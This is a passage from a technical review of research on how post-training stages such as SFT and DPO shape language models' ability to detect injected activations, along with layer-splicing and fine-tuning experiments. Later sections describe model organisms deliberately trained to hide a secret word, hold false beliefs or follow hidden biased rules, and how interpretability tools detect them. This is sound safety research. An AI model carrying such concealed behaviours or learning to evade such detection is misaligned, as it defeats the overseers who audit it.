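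The detection rate is the share of injection trials on which the model reports an injection, and the false-positive rate is the share of control trials on which it reports one. The team measures discrimination as the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. When the difference is zero, the model's reports contain no information about whether an injection took place.

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, with injections at layer 37 of 62 and a strength of 4. The instruct model detected 38% of injections across 500 concepts and produced no false positives. The base model reported an injection on 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials at strengths up to 4, but also on 42.3% of control trials. Because the two models had similar detection rates, the false positive rate was needed to tell them apart.

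The base model received the conversation as plain text with speaker labels, while the instruct model received it in its usual chat template. That difference probably doesn't explain the result. When the team gave the instruct model plain text as well, it detected fewer injections but still produced no false positives.

To find when the change happens, Macar and colleagues tested the four public checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B: base, SFT, DPO and the final model after reinforcement learning. The base and SFT models both had high false-positive rates and did not discriminate. The DPO checkpoint was the first with almost no false positives, and its discrimination was +9.8 percentage points, so it detected roughly one injection in ten. The SFT model scored −11.5, so it reported injections more often when there were none than when there were. One possible reason is that the judge counted incoherent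 answers as "no", so a model that says yes to nearly everything would score below zero if strong injections garbled some of its answers.

### Retraining from the SFT checkpoint

The released DPO checkpoint had a different objective, different data and more training than the SFT checkpoint, and any of these could have produced the jump. Macar and colleagues therefore trained their own versions, nearly always starting from the SFT checkpoint. For each version, they made one pass over 5,000 preference pairs from OLMo's public data. They used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The versions otherwise differed only in how the training used the pairs.

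Each pair has a preferred answer *y*₊ and a rejected answer *y*₋. Standard DPO minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(*y*₊) / π₀(*y*₊)) − log(π(*y*₋) / π₀(*y*₋)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one is higher under the model in training than under the frozen copy. The setting β scales that comparison.

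| Training | Discrimination, in points |
|---|---|
| None (released SFT checkpoint) | −11.5 ± 2.4 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 ± 1.6 |
| A different contrastive loss | +14.3 ± 1.6 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 ± 2.1 |
| DPO directly on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 ± 1.4 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected shuffled at random | +0.6 ± 2.8 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 ± 3.6 |
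| SFT on the preferred answers, with a penalty for drifting from the start | −15.6 ± 3.6 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected reversed | −21.8 ± 3.2 |
| Released DPO checkpoint, for comparison | +9.8 ± 0.5 |

These results support a causal claim that the released checkpoints could not. Standard and shuffled DPO use the same starting weights, text and loss. They differ only in whether the labels consistently mark the better answer, and that alone makes a 13.8-point difference. Imitating the preferred answers doesn't help, so exposure to good answers can't explain the difference. The result for DPO on the base model shows that SFT isn't necessary either.

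The subject of the training data seems to matter much less. The pairs fall into eight categories, including safety, code and mathematics. Leaving out any one category still gave between +8.3 and +14.2 points, and training on a single category gave between +3.8 and +14.9. Safety data alone gave the lowest score, +3.8, so the model probably did not learn the ability from examples about what an AI should say about itself.

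Macar and colleagues call the contrast between answers the primary driver. The result for shuffled pairs suggests that it is not the only one.

Shuffled pairs contain no consistent preference, but training on them still raised the score from −11.5 to +0.6, nearly half of the full improvement. Some of the gain must therefore come from something other than learning which answer is better, although only training on a consistent preference made the score clearly positive.

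The gain also comes largely from fewer false reports. A stricter measure, close to Lindsey's, is the share of injection trials on which the model both reported the injection and named the concept. That share was 7.0% after standard DPO and 4.6% after SFT on the preferred answers, a difference of only 2.4 points.

DPO did not produce the ability in OLMo when β was 0.5 instead of 0.1 (discrimination was −0.3). For Gemma, Macar and colleagues trained the base model with three values of β. The best run reached +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for Google's instruct model, and reproduced less than a fifth of that model's improvement over the base. They suggest that Google's post-training includes stages or data that they could not replicate. The small size of their training run may also have contributed to the gap, although a run of the same size was enough to beat the official checkpoint in OLMo.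 The experiments therefore show that preference training can produce some discrimination in both families, but not that it produced most of the discrimination in Google's instruct model.

### Whether post-training creates the ability or uncovers it

Macar and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in Gemma. They found "gate" features in later layers that push the model towards answering no. An injection activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates and let the model answer yes. The strongest gate responds clearly to injections in the instruct model and much more weakly in the base model. They infer that post-training developed the mechanism rather than merely exposing an existing one. In their abstract, they describe the circuit as absent from base models, which is a stronger claim than the evidence for this gate supports.

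Post-training also seems to hide part of the ability. When the team removed the refusal direction from Gemma's instruct model, detection at a strength of 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose only from 0% to 7.3%. When they trained a single vector and added it to the activations on every trial, detection of new concepts rose by about 75 points, with no false positives. A checkpoint can therefore score much lower than what its weights are capable of, and a drop between two stages doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost any ability.

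It is also unclear what the ability is. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any direct change to its activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell prompting and injection apart. Their reports may track whether something is unusual rather than whether someone has interfered with their activations. If so, Macar and colleagues traced the ability to report anomalies to DPO, and pretraining could supply much of what that ability requires.

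### Locating an altered sentence

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 models a different task. The model reads nine numbered sentences, one of which the researchers have altered internally, and answers with the number of that sentence. Chance is one in nine, or 11.1%. At every token of the chosen sentence, the team changed the activation at one layer:

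new activation = old activation + α · *r* · *v*

Here *v* is a direction of length 1, and *r* is the typical length of an activation at that layer. At α = 4, the added vector is four times as long as a typical activation. Half of the passages used concept vectors and half used random directions.

The 32B base model, which had no post-training, named the right sentence 89.6% of the time when the injection was at layer 0. When the team moved the injection to layer 6 and kept the strength at 4, the same model was right only 37.7% of the time. This 52-point gap, with no change in weights, is twice the gap between OLMo's SFT checkpoint and the best retrained version in the detection experiments.

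The choice of layer affects any comparison across training stages. Macar and colleagues chose layer 37 because Gemma's instruct model did best there, and they tested the base model at the same layer. If the base model detects injections better at another layer, it would look worse than it is. They report OLMo's results at three layers, which reduces this problem for OLMo but doesn't remove it. Rubin and colleagues chose layer 0 after seeing the results of a wider search, so their result could instead look stronger than it is.

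They also trained a probe to identify the altered sentence from activations at layer 24, and tracked the accuracy of both the probe and the model's own answers through pretraining. After 8.4 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of general pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was still at chance. In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Information about the location was therefore easy to decode from the activations long before the model could use it to answer. The comparison favours the probe, though, because it was trained on 288 labelled trials and the model was given none.

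In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) give evidence from a simpler version of the task that early checkpoints can answer multiple-choice questions. They showed OLMo 3.1 32B two sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them, and asked which it was. They used either dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero and scales up the rest, or Gaussian noise. Neither has any meaning that could steer the model towards particular words.

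The team tested ten checkpoints from the first phase of pretraining. Accuracy stayed near chance for most of that phase and rose only in the last few checkpoints. Checkpoints from well before the rise could answer easy questions about the content of two undisturbed sentences, so they had already learned to choose between A and B. The released base model did better than the last of the ten checkpoints, possibly because of the midtraining and long-text training between them. However, the team had calibrated the disturbances on the finished model, and earlier checkpoints may be more fragile, which could explain some of the late rise.

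The base model's success at locating alterations is consistent with its failure to detect them. Locating an alteration only requires finding the most unusual sentence, and the question already implies that there is one. A tendency to say yes can't help with this task. Detecting whether an alteration occurred requires a threshold for how unusual a sentence must be to count as altered. Rubin and colleagues say that their experiment does not test the kind of detection that Macar and colleagues attribute to DPO.

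### A change in sensitivity or in willingness to say yes

Fornasiere and colleagues also ran a yes-or-no version, which separates these explanations further. They showed the model a single sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it. The OLMo base model answered at chance whether or not the sentence was disturbed, although it could locate a disturbed sentence almost perfectly when they compared only its scores for "A" and "B". After SFT, the model said yes more often as the disturbance grew stronger. After DPO, it said yes less often at every strength.

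DPO made the model more inclined to say no whenever it was unsure, so that last drop doesn't show that the model lost an ability or learned to deny unusual experiences. The team tested this by asking questions with no correct answer, such as whether a coin they had flipped earlier had landed on heads. DPO reduced the rate of "yes" on these questions by even more.

Signal detection theory separates these two things. Sensitivity, *d*′, is how well someone can tell a signal from its absence, and the criterion, *c*, is how much evidence they require before saying yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where *H* is the detection rate, *F* is the false-positive rate and *z* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function:

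*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 1. With a neutral criterion of 0, it detects 69% of injections and has a false positive rate of 31%, a difference of 38 points. With a strict criterion of 1.5, it detects 16% and has a false positive rate of 2%, a difference of 14 points. The discrimination score that Macar and colleagues use would fall by nearly two thirds, even though the model can still distinguish trials with and without an injection equally well.

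Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that DPO raised OLMo's criterion without lowering its sensitivity. Macar and colleagues' results partly fit this account, since DPO nearly eliminated false positives in their experiments too. But a stricter criterion can't fully explain their results, because DPO took the score from −11.5 to +9.8, and under these formulas changing the criterion cannot turn a score of zero or less into a positive one.

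The two studies disagree more directly about SFT, as the table shows.

| Task | Base model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a concept vector (Macar and colleagues) | No discrimination | No discrimination | Detects some, almost no false positives |
| Detect dropout or noise (Fornasiere and colleagues) | At chance | "Yes" rises with strength | "Yes" still rises, but less often |
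| Locate dropout or noise among two sentences (Fornasiere and colleagues) | Above chance | Above 95% | Above 95% |
| Locate a vector among nine sentences (Rubin and colleagues) | 89.6% at the best setting | Not tested | Not tested |

Both detection experiments used OLMo 3.1 32B. Macar and colleagues injected a concept at one layer and had a judge assess free-form answers, whereas Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer and compared the model's scores for fixed options. Neither team tried the other's method, so it isn't clear whether the kind of disturbance or the way of answering explains the disagreement. For now, DPO is the stage at which OLMo begins to detect injected concepts under one procedure, not alterations in general.

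Other properties change at other stages. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed OLMo 2 7B on a task that involved recalling information from its prompt. Failures fell from 194 out of 400 to 58 after SFT, then only to 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. A probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT, then levelled off. According to the paper, such comparisons are observational and do not isolate the effect of a training objective.

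*Represented but misread* used released checkpoints from different training stages to study whether models can tell AI-written German texts from human ones. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but post-training lowered the sensitivity of the models' own answers by an average of 0.34. In the two models with a checkpoint for every stage, the drop happened during SFT. Joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another showed that the weights responsible for the drop were mostly in the early layers. Comparing scores across checkpoints could not have shown where in the network the change occurred.

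### Untrained networks as a control

Researchers can test what an architecture can do without training by examining a model at its random starting weights. Rubin and colleagues applied their probe to OLMo 3 32B at step 0, before the first update. The probe identified the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

They then built three more networks with new random weights and removed the instructions and the question from the prompt. When they injected a vector eight times as long as a typical activation at layer 6, probes identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time immediately after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later. Without an injection, the probes scored 11.5% and 10.9%. When the team blocked all attention from later tokens to the altered sentence, the disturbance disappeared completely from those tokens, which shows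 that attention carries it forward.

An alteration can therefore leave a readable trace of its location without pretraining. This conclusion about architecture is limited, because the probe was trained even though the network was not, and an untrained network can't report anything. In the experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues, the step-0 checkpoint never answered "A" or "B". Rubin and colleagues tested only OLMo's design, so their results don't show whether another architecture would leave a weaker trace.

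Training makes a large difference when the alteration is smaller. When the vector injected at layer 0 was as long as a typical activation, the probe's accuracy rose from 18.3% at step 0 to 76.9% after 8.4 billion tokens. Rubin and colleagues did not draw a similar conclusion from the version without a question, where probes on the pretrained model scored about 14% even with no injection. That is slightly but significantly above chance, and they could not find out why.

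An untrained control can also show that a measurement has little to do with what a model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied such a control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Researchers often judge an autoencoder's latents by having a language model explain each one, then testing whether the explanation predicts where the latent is active. A high score seems to show that the autoencoder has found concepts the network uses.

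Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered copies of each. One copy had the model's original weights from step 0. In another, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance as the trained one. A third kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and randomised everything else. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the gap was clearer in the smallest models.

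The most informative comparison kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which destroyed the structure of the text. Explanation scores fell almost to chance, whereas they were high with random weights and structured text, so much of the score must come from the text. A random network can pass on regularities in its input, such as a particular word appearing, and the autoencoder picks them up.

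Agreement between a trained model and its untrained copy is therefore weak evidence that the architecture produced a property. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, nothing in the text showed which sentence they had altered, and the probes without an injection confirmed this. In Heap and colleagues' experiment, the signal was not separate from the text in this way, so they needed the extra control.

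The choice of untrained copy also matters. On several measures, the copies with matched random weights resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 copy did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, and the matched copies keep the trained size. A difference between a trained model and its step-0 copy could therefore reflect the size of the weights rather than anything they encode.

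The team did find one measure that distinguished trained from random networks. In trained models, latents in deeper layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Most latents in the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens, even in deep layers.

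## Fine-tuning experiments that change one ingredient

Released models rarely differ in only one way, so researchers who want to know which part of fine-tuning matters often do the fine-tuning themselves. They start every run from the same weights and change one ingredient, such as the objective, the data or the wording of the requests. Repeating the runs with new seeds shows how much of any difference is due to chance. The retraining experiments on OLMo used this design to link its detection of injected concepts to preference training.

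Changing only one ingredient is often hard. For example, a model may need ten times as many examples to pick up a habit from one kind of training as from another. Researchers can then match the amount of training or the strength of the habit, but not both, and their choice affects what the comparison tests.

### Whether late changes depend on early ones

Fine-tuning changes weights throughout a network. To measure how much the changes in late layers depend on those in early layers, Zhou split a base model *B* and its descendant *D* at the same layer (layer 19 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B) and ran all four combinations of early and late parts. The parts are compatible because *D* started from *B*'s weights.

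Zhou had both models continue the same prompt, always choosing the most likely token, until they first disagreed. At that position, *t*₊ is the descendant's choice and *t*₋ is the base model's. For early layers *U* and late layers *L*, the score is the lead of the descendant's token:

Y(U, L) = logit(*t*₊) − logit(*t*₋)

Replacing the base model's late layers with the descendant's changes this score. The change is Δ_B when the early layers come from the base model and Δ_D when they come from the descendant:

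Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

C is an interaction, calculated like the one between architecture and recipe, except that here Zhou could fill all four cells. If C is near zero, the late changes work about equally well with either model's early layers. If C is positive, they work better with the descendant's own early layers.

OpenMath2 is Llama 3.1 8B with extra training in mathematics. On mathematics prompts, its late layers raised the score by 3.430 logits with the base model's early layers and by 3.275 with OpenMath2's own. C is therefore about −0.15, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The late layers push the output toward OpenMath2's answers about as strongly when their input comes from a model without the mathematics training. Measuring only Δ_D would have shown a large effect in the late layers, but not whether it depended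 on the early ones.

The other released descendants behave differently. The table gives C for all seven on one mixed set of 1,400 prompts.

| Descendant of Llama 3.1 8B | C, in logits |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu, after SFT | +0.46 |
| DeepSeek R1-Distill | +1.39 |
| Meta Instruct | +1.57 |
| Hermes 3 | +1.65 |
| Tulu, after DPO | +1.73 |
| Tulu, final | +2.20 |

Architecture can't explain this spread, but data, objectives or training history could. The three Tulu models are successive stages of one model, and C rises at each stage, but Zhou does not attribute the increases to SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning themselves. The measurement also differs slightly between models, because Zhou scores each descendant where it first differs from the base, so the seven figures come from different tokens in different texts.

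C also depends on the prompts. OpenMath2 scores −0.15 on mathematics and −0.54 on the mixed set, and Meta's Instruct model scores +1.57 on the mixed set and +1.25 on another set of 600 prompts. Because each value describes a pair of models on a set of prompts, a single value can't characterise a training recipe.

To test whether further training of any kind would raise C, Zhou trained the same base model on more code or more biomedical text. Each version became nearly 5% better at predicting new text in its field, but C on the mixed prompts was −0.002 for the code version and +0.018 for the biomedical version. On biomedical prompts, C for the biomedical version reached +0.28. Extra training alone is therefore not enough to produce the large values in the table, at least at this modest scale.

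Zhou also tested base and instruction-tuned pairs from five families, and C was positive in every one, averaging +1.68. It stayed positive wherever Zhou placed the cut, from 40% of the way through the network to the last layer. Zhou separately tested whether disagreements between models affect answers to school mathematics problems. At the first disagreement over a meaningful word, Zhou forced Meta's Instruct model to use either its own token or the base model's, then let it finish. It got 74.9% of the answers right with its own token and 71.7% with the base model's. The choice of token can thus affect the answer, but the test is not direct evidence about C, because none of the joined models wrote a full answer.

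### The same answers with different requests

To find something that does change C, Zhou fine-tuned two base models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each training example was a short problem with an answer in plain text, JSON, XML or backwards spelling. One version of the training used an ordinary instruction to specify the format, and the other used a made-up code such as "::DAX::". Both versions used the same problems, target answers, optimiser and number of updates.

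Zhou trained each version with three seeds on 1,928 examples and tested it on 468 cases built from new problems. The score again compares two tokens, but now at the start of the answer. One is the correct token, and the other is the wrong token that the base model rates highest when the prompt doesn't mention a format.

| Base model | Seed | C with ordinary instructions | C with codes | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
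| Qwen3 4B | 60 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 61 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3 4B | 62 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

The average shift was +5.56 logits on Qwen (95% confidence interval 3.07 to 9.47) and +4.18 on Llama (2.11 to 6.70). All the models followed the requested format at least 99.8% of the time, and the two versions changed the weights by similar amounts. So models can learn the same answers equally well but differ in how much their late layers depend on their early ones.

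The direction of the shift is well supported, since it was the same in all six comparisons. Its size is much less certain, because the largest shift on each base model is about three times the smallest, and three seeds are too few to estimate what a typical run would give. Made-up codes also don't always produce a positive C. On Llama, C stayed negative in two of the three runs.

The size of the shift also depends on which incorrect token is compared with the correct one. Zhou at first chose the incorrect token separately for the two versions, found that the choices matched in only 2 of 468 cases, and switched to a shared token before combining the results. If the score uses only the correct token, the shift hardly changes on Llama (+4.13) but falls to +2.15 on Qwen, with an interval from 0.06 to 5.05.

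Zhou's tentative explanation is that the base model already understands ordinary instructions, so its early layers give the late layers information they can use. A made-up code means nothing to the base model. If that is right, part of the result is unsurprising, because the early layers of a model that never learned the code can't pass on its meaning. But the late layers could have learned to interpret the code themselves, and the experiment suggests they did so only partly, if at all.

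The experiment shows that the target answers alone don't determine how fine-tuning organises a network. It doesn't identify the mechanism or explain the spread among the seven released models, which differ in far more than the wording of requests.

### Why late layers change most

Many fine-tuning methods concentrate on late layers, on the assumption that those layers change most. Late layers usually do change most, but perhaps only because they receive larger updates, since training computes the error at the output and works backwards from there.

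Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, measured how much fine-tuning changes activations at different depths, using 240 runs on 15 models, including two that are not transformers. Billa ran 290 test inputs through each model before and after fine-tuning. At each of seven depths, Billa rotated one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible, then measured the remaining distance. A line fitted to the seven distances has a positive slope if activations nearer the output changed more. Under ordinary training, the slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs.

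Billa then repeated some of the runs with a control that equalises the updates. After each training step, it rescales the change Δ*W* in each layer's weights *W* so that

‖Δ*W*‖ / ‖*W*‖ = 0.001

Every layer then moves by the same proportion of its size, in the direction the optimiser computed. The slope should disappear if it came only from larger updates in late layers.

The table shows the slopes for two of the objectives Billa used. One is the model's own pretraining objective, predicting the next token or, for BERT, missing tokens. The other is SimCSE, a contrastive objective that trains a model to produce similar activations when it processes the same sentence twice and dissimilar activations for different sentences. In a sequential block, the output of attention feeds into the next part of the layer, while in a parallel block both parts take the same input and the layer adds their outputs.

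| Model | Blocks | Pretraining objective: ordinary | Pretraining objective: equalised | SimCSE: ordinary | SimCSE: equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| OPT 125M | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia 160M | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen 350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |

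Larger updates can't be the whole explanation, because the slope survives in several models and gets steeper in OPT and GPT-2. They could fully explain the slope in Pythia, where it vanishes. Across all the objectives, Billa counts 10 of 12 slopes as surviving in models with sequential blocks and 2 of 8 in models with parallel blocks. The second count leaves out a slope of 0.018 in Pythia that Billa includes in a separate count by objective, so the cutoff between surviving and vanishing isn't entirely consistent.

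These results suggest that architecture determines whether the slope survives, but they can't establish it, because the models also differ in pretraining data, size and tokeniser (the rule for splitting text into tokens). Billa acknowledges that a causal claim would need models that differ only in their blocks. The order of the slopes also reversed in larger models, which casts doubt on the architectural explanation. With the pretraining objective and equalised updates, OPT 1.3B had a slope of 0.099 and Pythia 1.4B had a slope of 0.265. Billa ran the control only once on each of the larger models.

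The control can also create effects of its own. On models that predict the next token, contrastive objectives send almost no signal to the early layers. Rescaling then magnifies tiny updates that are mostly noise, which changes the early layers a lot and flattens the slope. A vanished slope under SimCSE may therefore reflect the control more than the model. For BERT, the ordinary runs also made three passes through the data, while the equalised runs made only one.

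Under ordinary training, architecture is more closely related to how concentrated the change is. By another measure of change, the final layer accounts for 98% to 100% of the total across the seven depths in GPT-2 and OPT, but about half in Pythia and CodeGen. These models don't share a pretraining recipe either, so the same objection applies.

### Traces of narrow training

Researchers also use fine-tuning to build test cases for interpretability tools. They train a model, called a model organism, to have a known unusual behaviour, then check whether a tool can uncover it. The test is misleading if the tool detects traces of the training method that would be absent if the model had acquired the behaviour naturally.

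Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this happens often. They examined 33 model organisms built on seven models, including models trained to believe false facts, give risky financial advice or hide a secret word. They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 ordinary web texts, not chosen for any connection to the training, and averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations for the first five tokens.

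The average difference still revealed the training topic. When the team converted it into tokens, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the best position were relevant to that topic. When they added it to the organism's activations as a steering vector, the organism wrote text resembling its training data. An AI agent with this information identified the general training topic for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without it, which could send 50 prompts to each model, did so for 39%.

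Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time. To test this, they computed the average difference between the organism's activations and the original model's, then replaced the organism's activations along that direction with the original model's. Predictions on the training data got worse in all three models they tried. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two, as expected if the trace were a harmful by-product. In the third, a Gemma model, replacing almost any direction disrupted the model, so the test on ordinary text was inconclusive.

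Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces, even at one unrelated example for every ten on the topic. In Llama 3.2 1B, this reduced the trace to the level of the control, but the model also learned the false facts less well, so part of the reduction could come from a weaker behaviour. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left few or no traces.

Narrow training can change a model's activations regardless of the behaviour it teaches. A study that compares a narrowly trained model with its original therefore needs a control model, narrowly trained on a different behaviour, before it can link the difference in activations to the behaviour.

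### One behaviour, seven training methods

In July 2026, Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the training method affects how easily tools find the same behaviour. They used 54 model organisms, including repeats with different data or a different data order. The planted behaviours were the preference for Italian food, false beliefs about baking cakes, and a fixation on submarines in military discussions.

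The first of the seven methods mixes examples of the quirk into the model's original DPO data, where they make up less than 2.5% of the total. The other six train a finished model further, using DPO, SFT on conversations that show the quirk, or SFT on documents that describe it. Each of these three types of training has one version that uses only quirk data and another that adds an equal amount of unrelated data.

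A more strongly trained quirk would probably be easier to find, so the team adjusted the length of training and the learning rate until the methods produced the quirk about equally often. With OLMo 2 1B, all seven methods produced the false baking beliefs 23% to 31% of the time on prompts that invite them. For the submarine quirk, the rate was 75% to 81% across the five methods in the main comparison.

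The tools still gave very different results. The logit lens, one of these tools, converts an activation directly into token probabilities. The team applied it to the difference in activations between each organism and its original model, then added up the probability of tokens related to the quirk. At the last layer, submarine tokens received 0.687 of the probability after SFT on quirk conversations alone, the highest of the five models, but 0.034 when the quirk was part of the original DPO. One layer earlier, the same SFT model had the lowest value of the five, 0.003.

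No training method consistently made the quirks easiest or hardest for every tool to detect. Mixing the quirk into the original DPO usually gave the lowest or second-lowest score with two of the tools, steering and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Shuffling the training data made little difference, but the team checked this only for the baking quirk. The tools rarely find that quirk in any version, so its scores have little room to vary.

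The experiment supports the conclusion that the training procedure matters. The team also lists the objective as a cause, but the evidence for that is weaker because the methods differ in other ways too. For the baking quirk, SFT on documents alone used 960 examples, while the original DPO run with the quirk mixed in used 378,301 examples at a quarter of the learning rate. The SFT run also started from a checkpoint taken after DPO, and the mixed-in run from one taken before it. Much of the difference between the methods follows from the decision to equalise the behaviour.

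That decision may also explain why two studies disagree about the effect of adding unrelated training data. Minder and colleagues found that it consistently made fine-tuning easier to miss. In eight comparisons, Szablewski and colleagues found that it made the quirk harder for activation oracles to find in two cases, easier in two, and about the same in four. Minder and colleagues used a fixed number of examples about the false facts, so the model's belief in them weakened when unrelated data was added. Szablewski and colleagues let the number of quirk examples vary to keep the behaviour equally strong. For the baking quirk with DPO, they trained on about 6,750 quirk examples when unrelated data was included and 2,688 when it wasn't.

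Szablewski and colleagues suspected that models with equal quirk rates might still differ in other behavior. The October version of their paper covers 61 trained organisms and adds 96 "student" models, most of which learned a quirk only by imitating the outputs of one of those organisms. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, so OLMo students imitated Gemma teachers and Gemma students imitated OLMo teachers. At matched quirk rates, activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in students of the same architecture. The rate was lowest, at 5.6%, for students whose teachers had learned through DPO.

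This makes it less likely that the quirk itself produced the high scores in the directly trained models. The team suggests that the original training data had an unnatural style, which the students were never exposed to because they were trained on their teachers' ordinary writing. They have not tested that explanation separately.

### Side effects of the training

Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) compared several published sets of model organisms with the models they came from. Most had less consistent preferences and followed instructions less well, although many kept their general knowledge. One group was trained on documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4, and 15.2% of its answers mentioned the system or the fictional laboratory behind it.

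Commenters disputed how serious this is. One pointed out that training a model to be poetic or flattering should make it follow precise instructions less well. A developer of some of the organisms said the team had trained them without reasoning and in a new chat format, which probably explains the broken reasoning that Arcadia Alignment reported. If so, the format was an extra ingredient that changed along with the behaviour.

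Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, asked whether such damage affects what interpretability tools find. They retested 19 of the organisms from Szablewski and colleagues and found that the logit lens worked better on the less damaged ones. Its success correlated with the model's general knowledge (0.76) and conversation quality (0.61). Damage therefore doesn't simply make a planted behaviour easier to see. But the training method may have affected both the damage and how well the logit lens worked, and 19 models from a few methods aren't enough to separate the effect of damage from that of the method.

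Wang and colleagues had more control in a second experiment, which used 80 model organisms that follow a hidden rule when making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. The original developers had trained these with SFT. Wang and colleagues retrained each one from the same starting model and with the same rule, but used DPO, which restored much of the lost quality in conversation and reasoning. The logit lens improved most where general knowledge and conversation improved most. Neither the starting model nor the rule can explain the differences between the two versions of an organism, because both versions share them. However, the form of the training data changed along with the objective, because DPO needs pairs of answers. The originals had also learned to answer with a single word and no explanation.

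Wang and colleagues then planted three biases in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, such as a tendency to choose lower doses for Asian patients. Among models that had learned the bias well enough, those trained with DPO kept more of their medical accuracy than those trained with SFT. The team also tried averaging the weights of a trained model with those of its original:

new weights = (1 − *q*) · original weights + *q* · trained weights

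This changes one number and needs no further training. In one model with an age bias, lowering *q* from 1 to 0.8 left the strength of the bias about the same (0.72 before, about 0.75 after). As *q* fell further, medical accuracy and the naturalness of the model's reasoning continued to recover, but below about 0.6 the bias no longer met the team's threshold.

The biased models had almost no readable trace in their activations even when trained without unrelated data, so narrow training doesn't always leave one. Adding unrelated chat data made their written reasoning less like the original model's in all six comparisons, partly because the models copied the chat data's formatting. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against adding such data unless there is another reason to do so. Minder and colleagues, who were trying to prevent a different side effect, recommend adding as much as possible.

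Wang and colleagues had an AI agent investigate 163 biased models. For the racial bias, a tool similar to the logit lens revealed more about the bias in models with better medical accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. For the gender bias, it revealed less in models that were better at conversation, with a correlation of −0.40. The team describes the link between damage and readability as correlational. Since even its direction depends on the bias and the measure of damage, researchers don't yet have a general correction to apply when comparing two training methods.

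## Repeated pretraining runs with the same data and architecture

Fine-tuning experiments usually start every model from the same weights, so they can't show how much a result depends on the pretraining run that produced those weights. Seven descendants of one Llama base might share a property that a second base, with the same design and data, would lack. Finding out requires pretraining the model again, which takes a lot of compute. One run of a model with 1 billion parameters took Chang and colleagues about four days on eight GPUs. They cite a study of ten runs at 7 billion parameters, each taking about 15,000 GPU-hours.

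### Model sets with repeated runs

Most of the evidence comes from three public sets of small models. In 2021, Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs, 25 copies of BERT-Base (an early transformer that fills in missing words) that differ in starting weights and data order. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs to the original one at each of five Pythia sizes. *DataDecide* (2025) introduced models pretrained on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, and *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) reports three seeds for each combination.

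| Set | Sizes | Datasets | Runs per configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | One (BERT-Base) | 1 | 25 |
| PolyPythias | Five, from 14 million to 410 million parameters | 1 | 10 |
| DataDecide | 14, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters | 25 | 3 |

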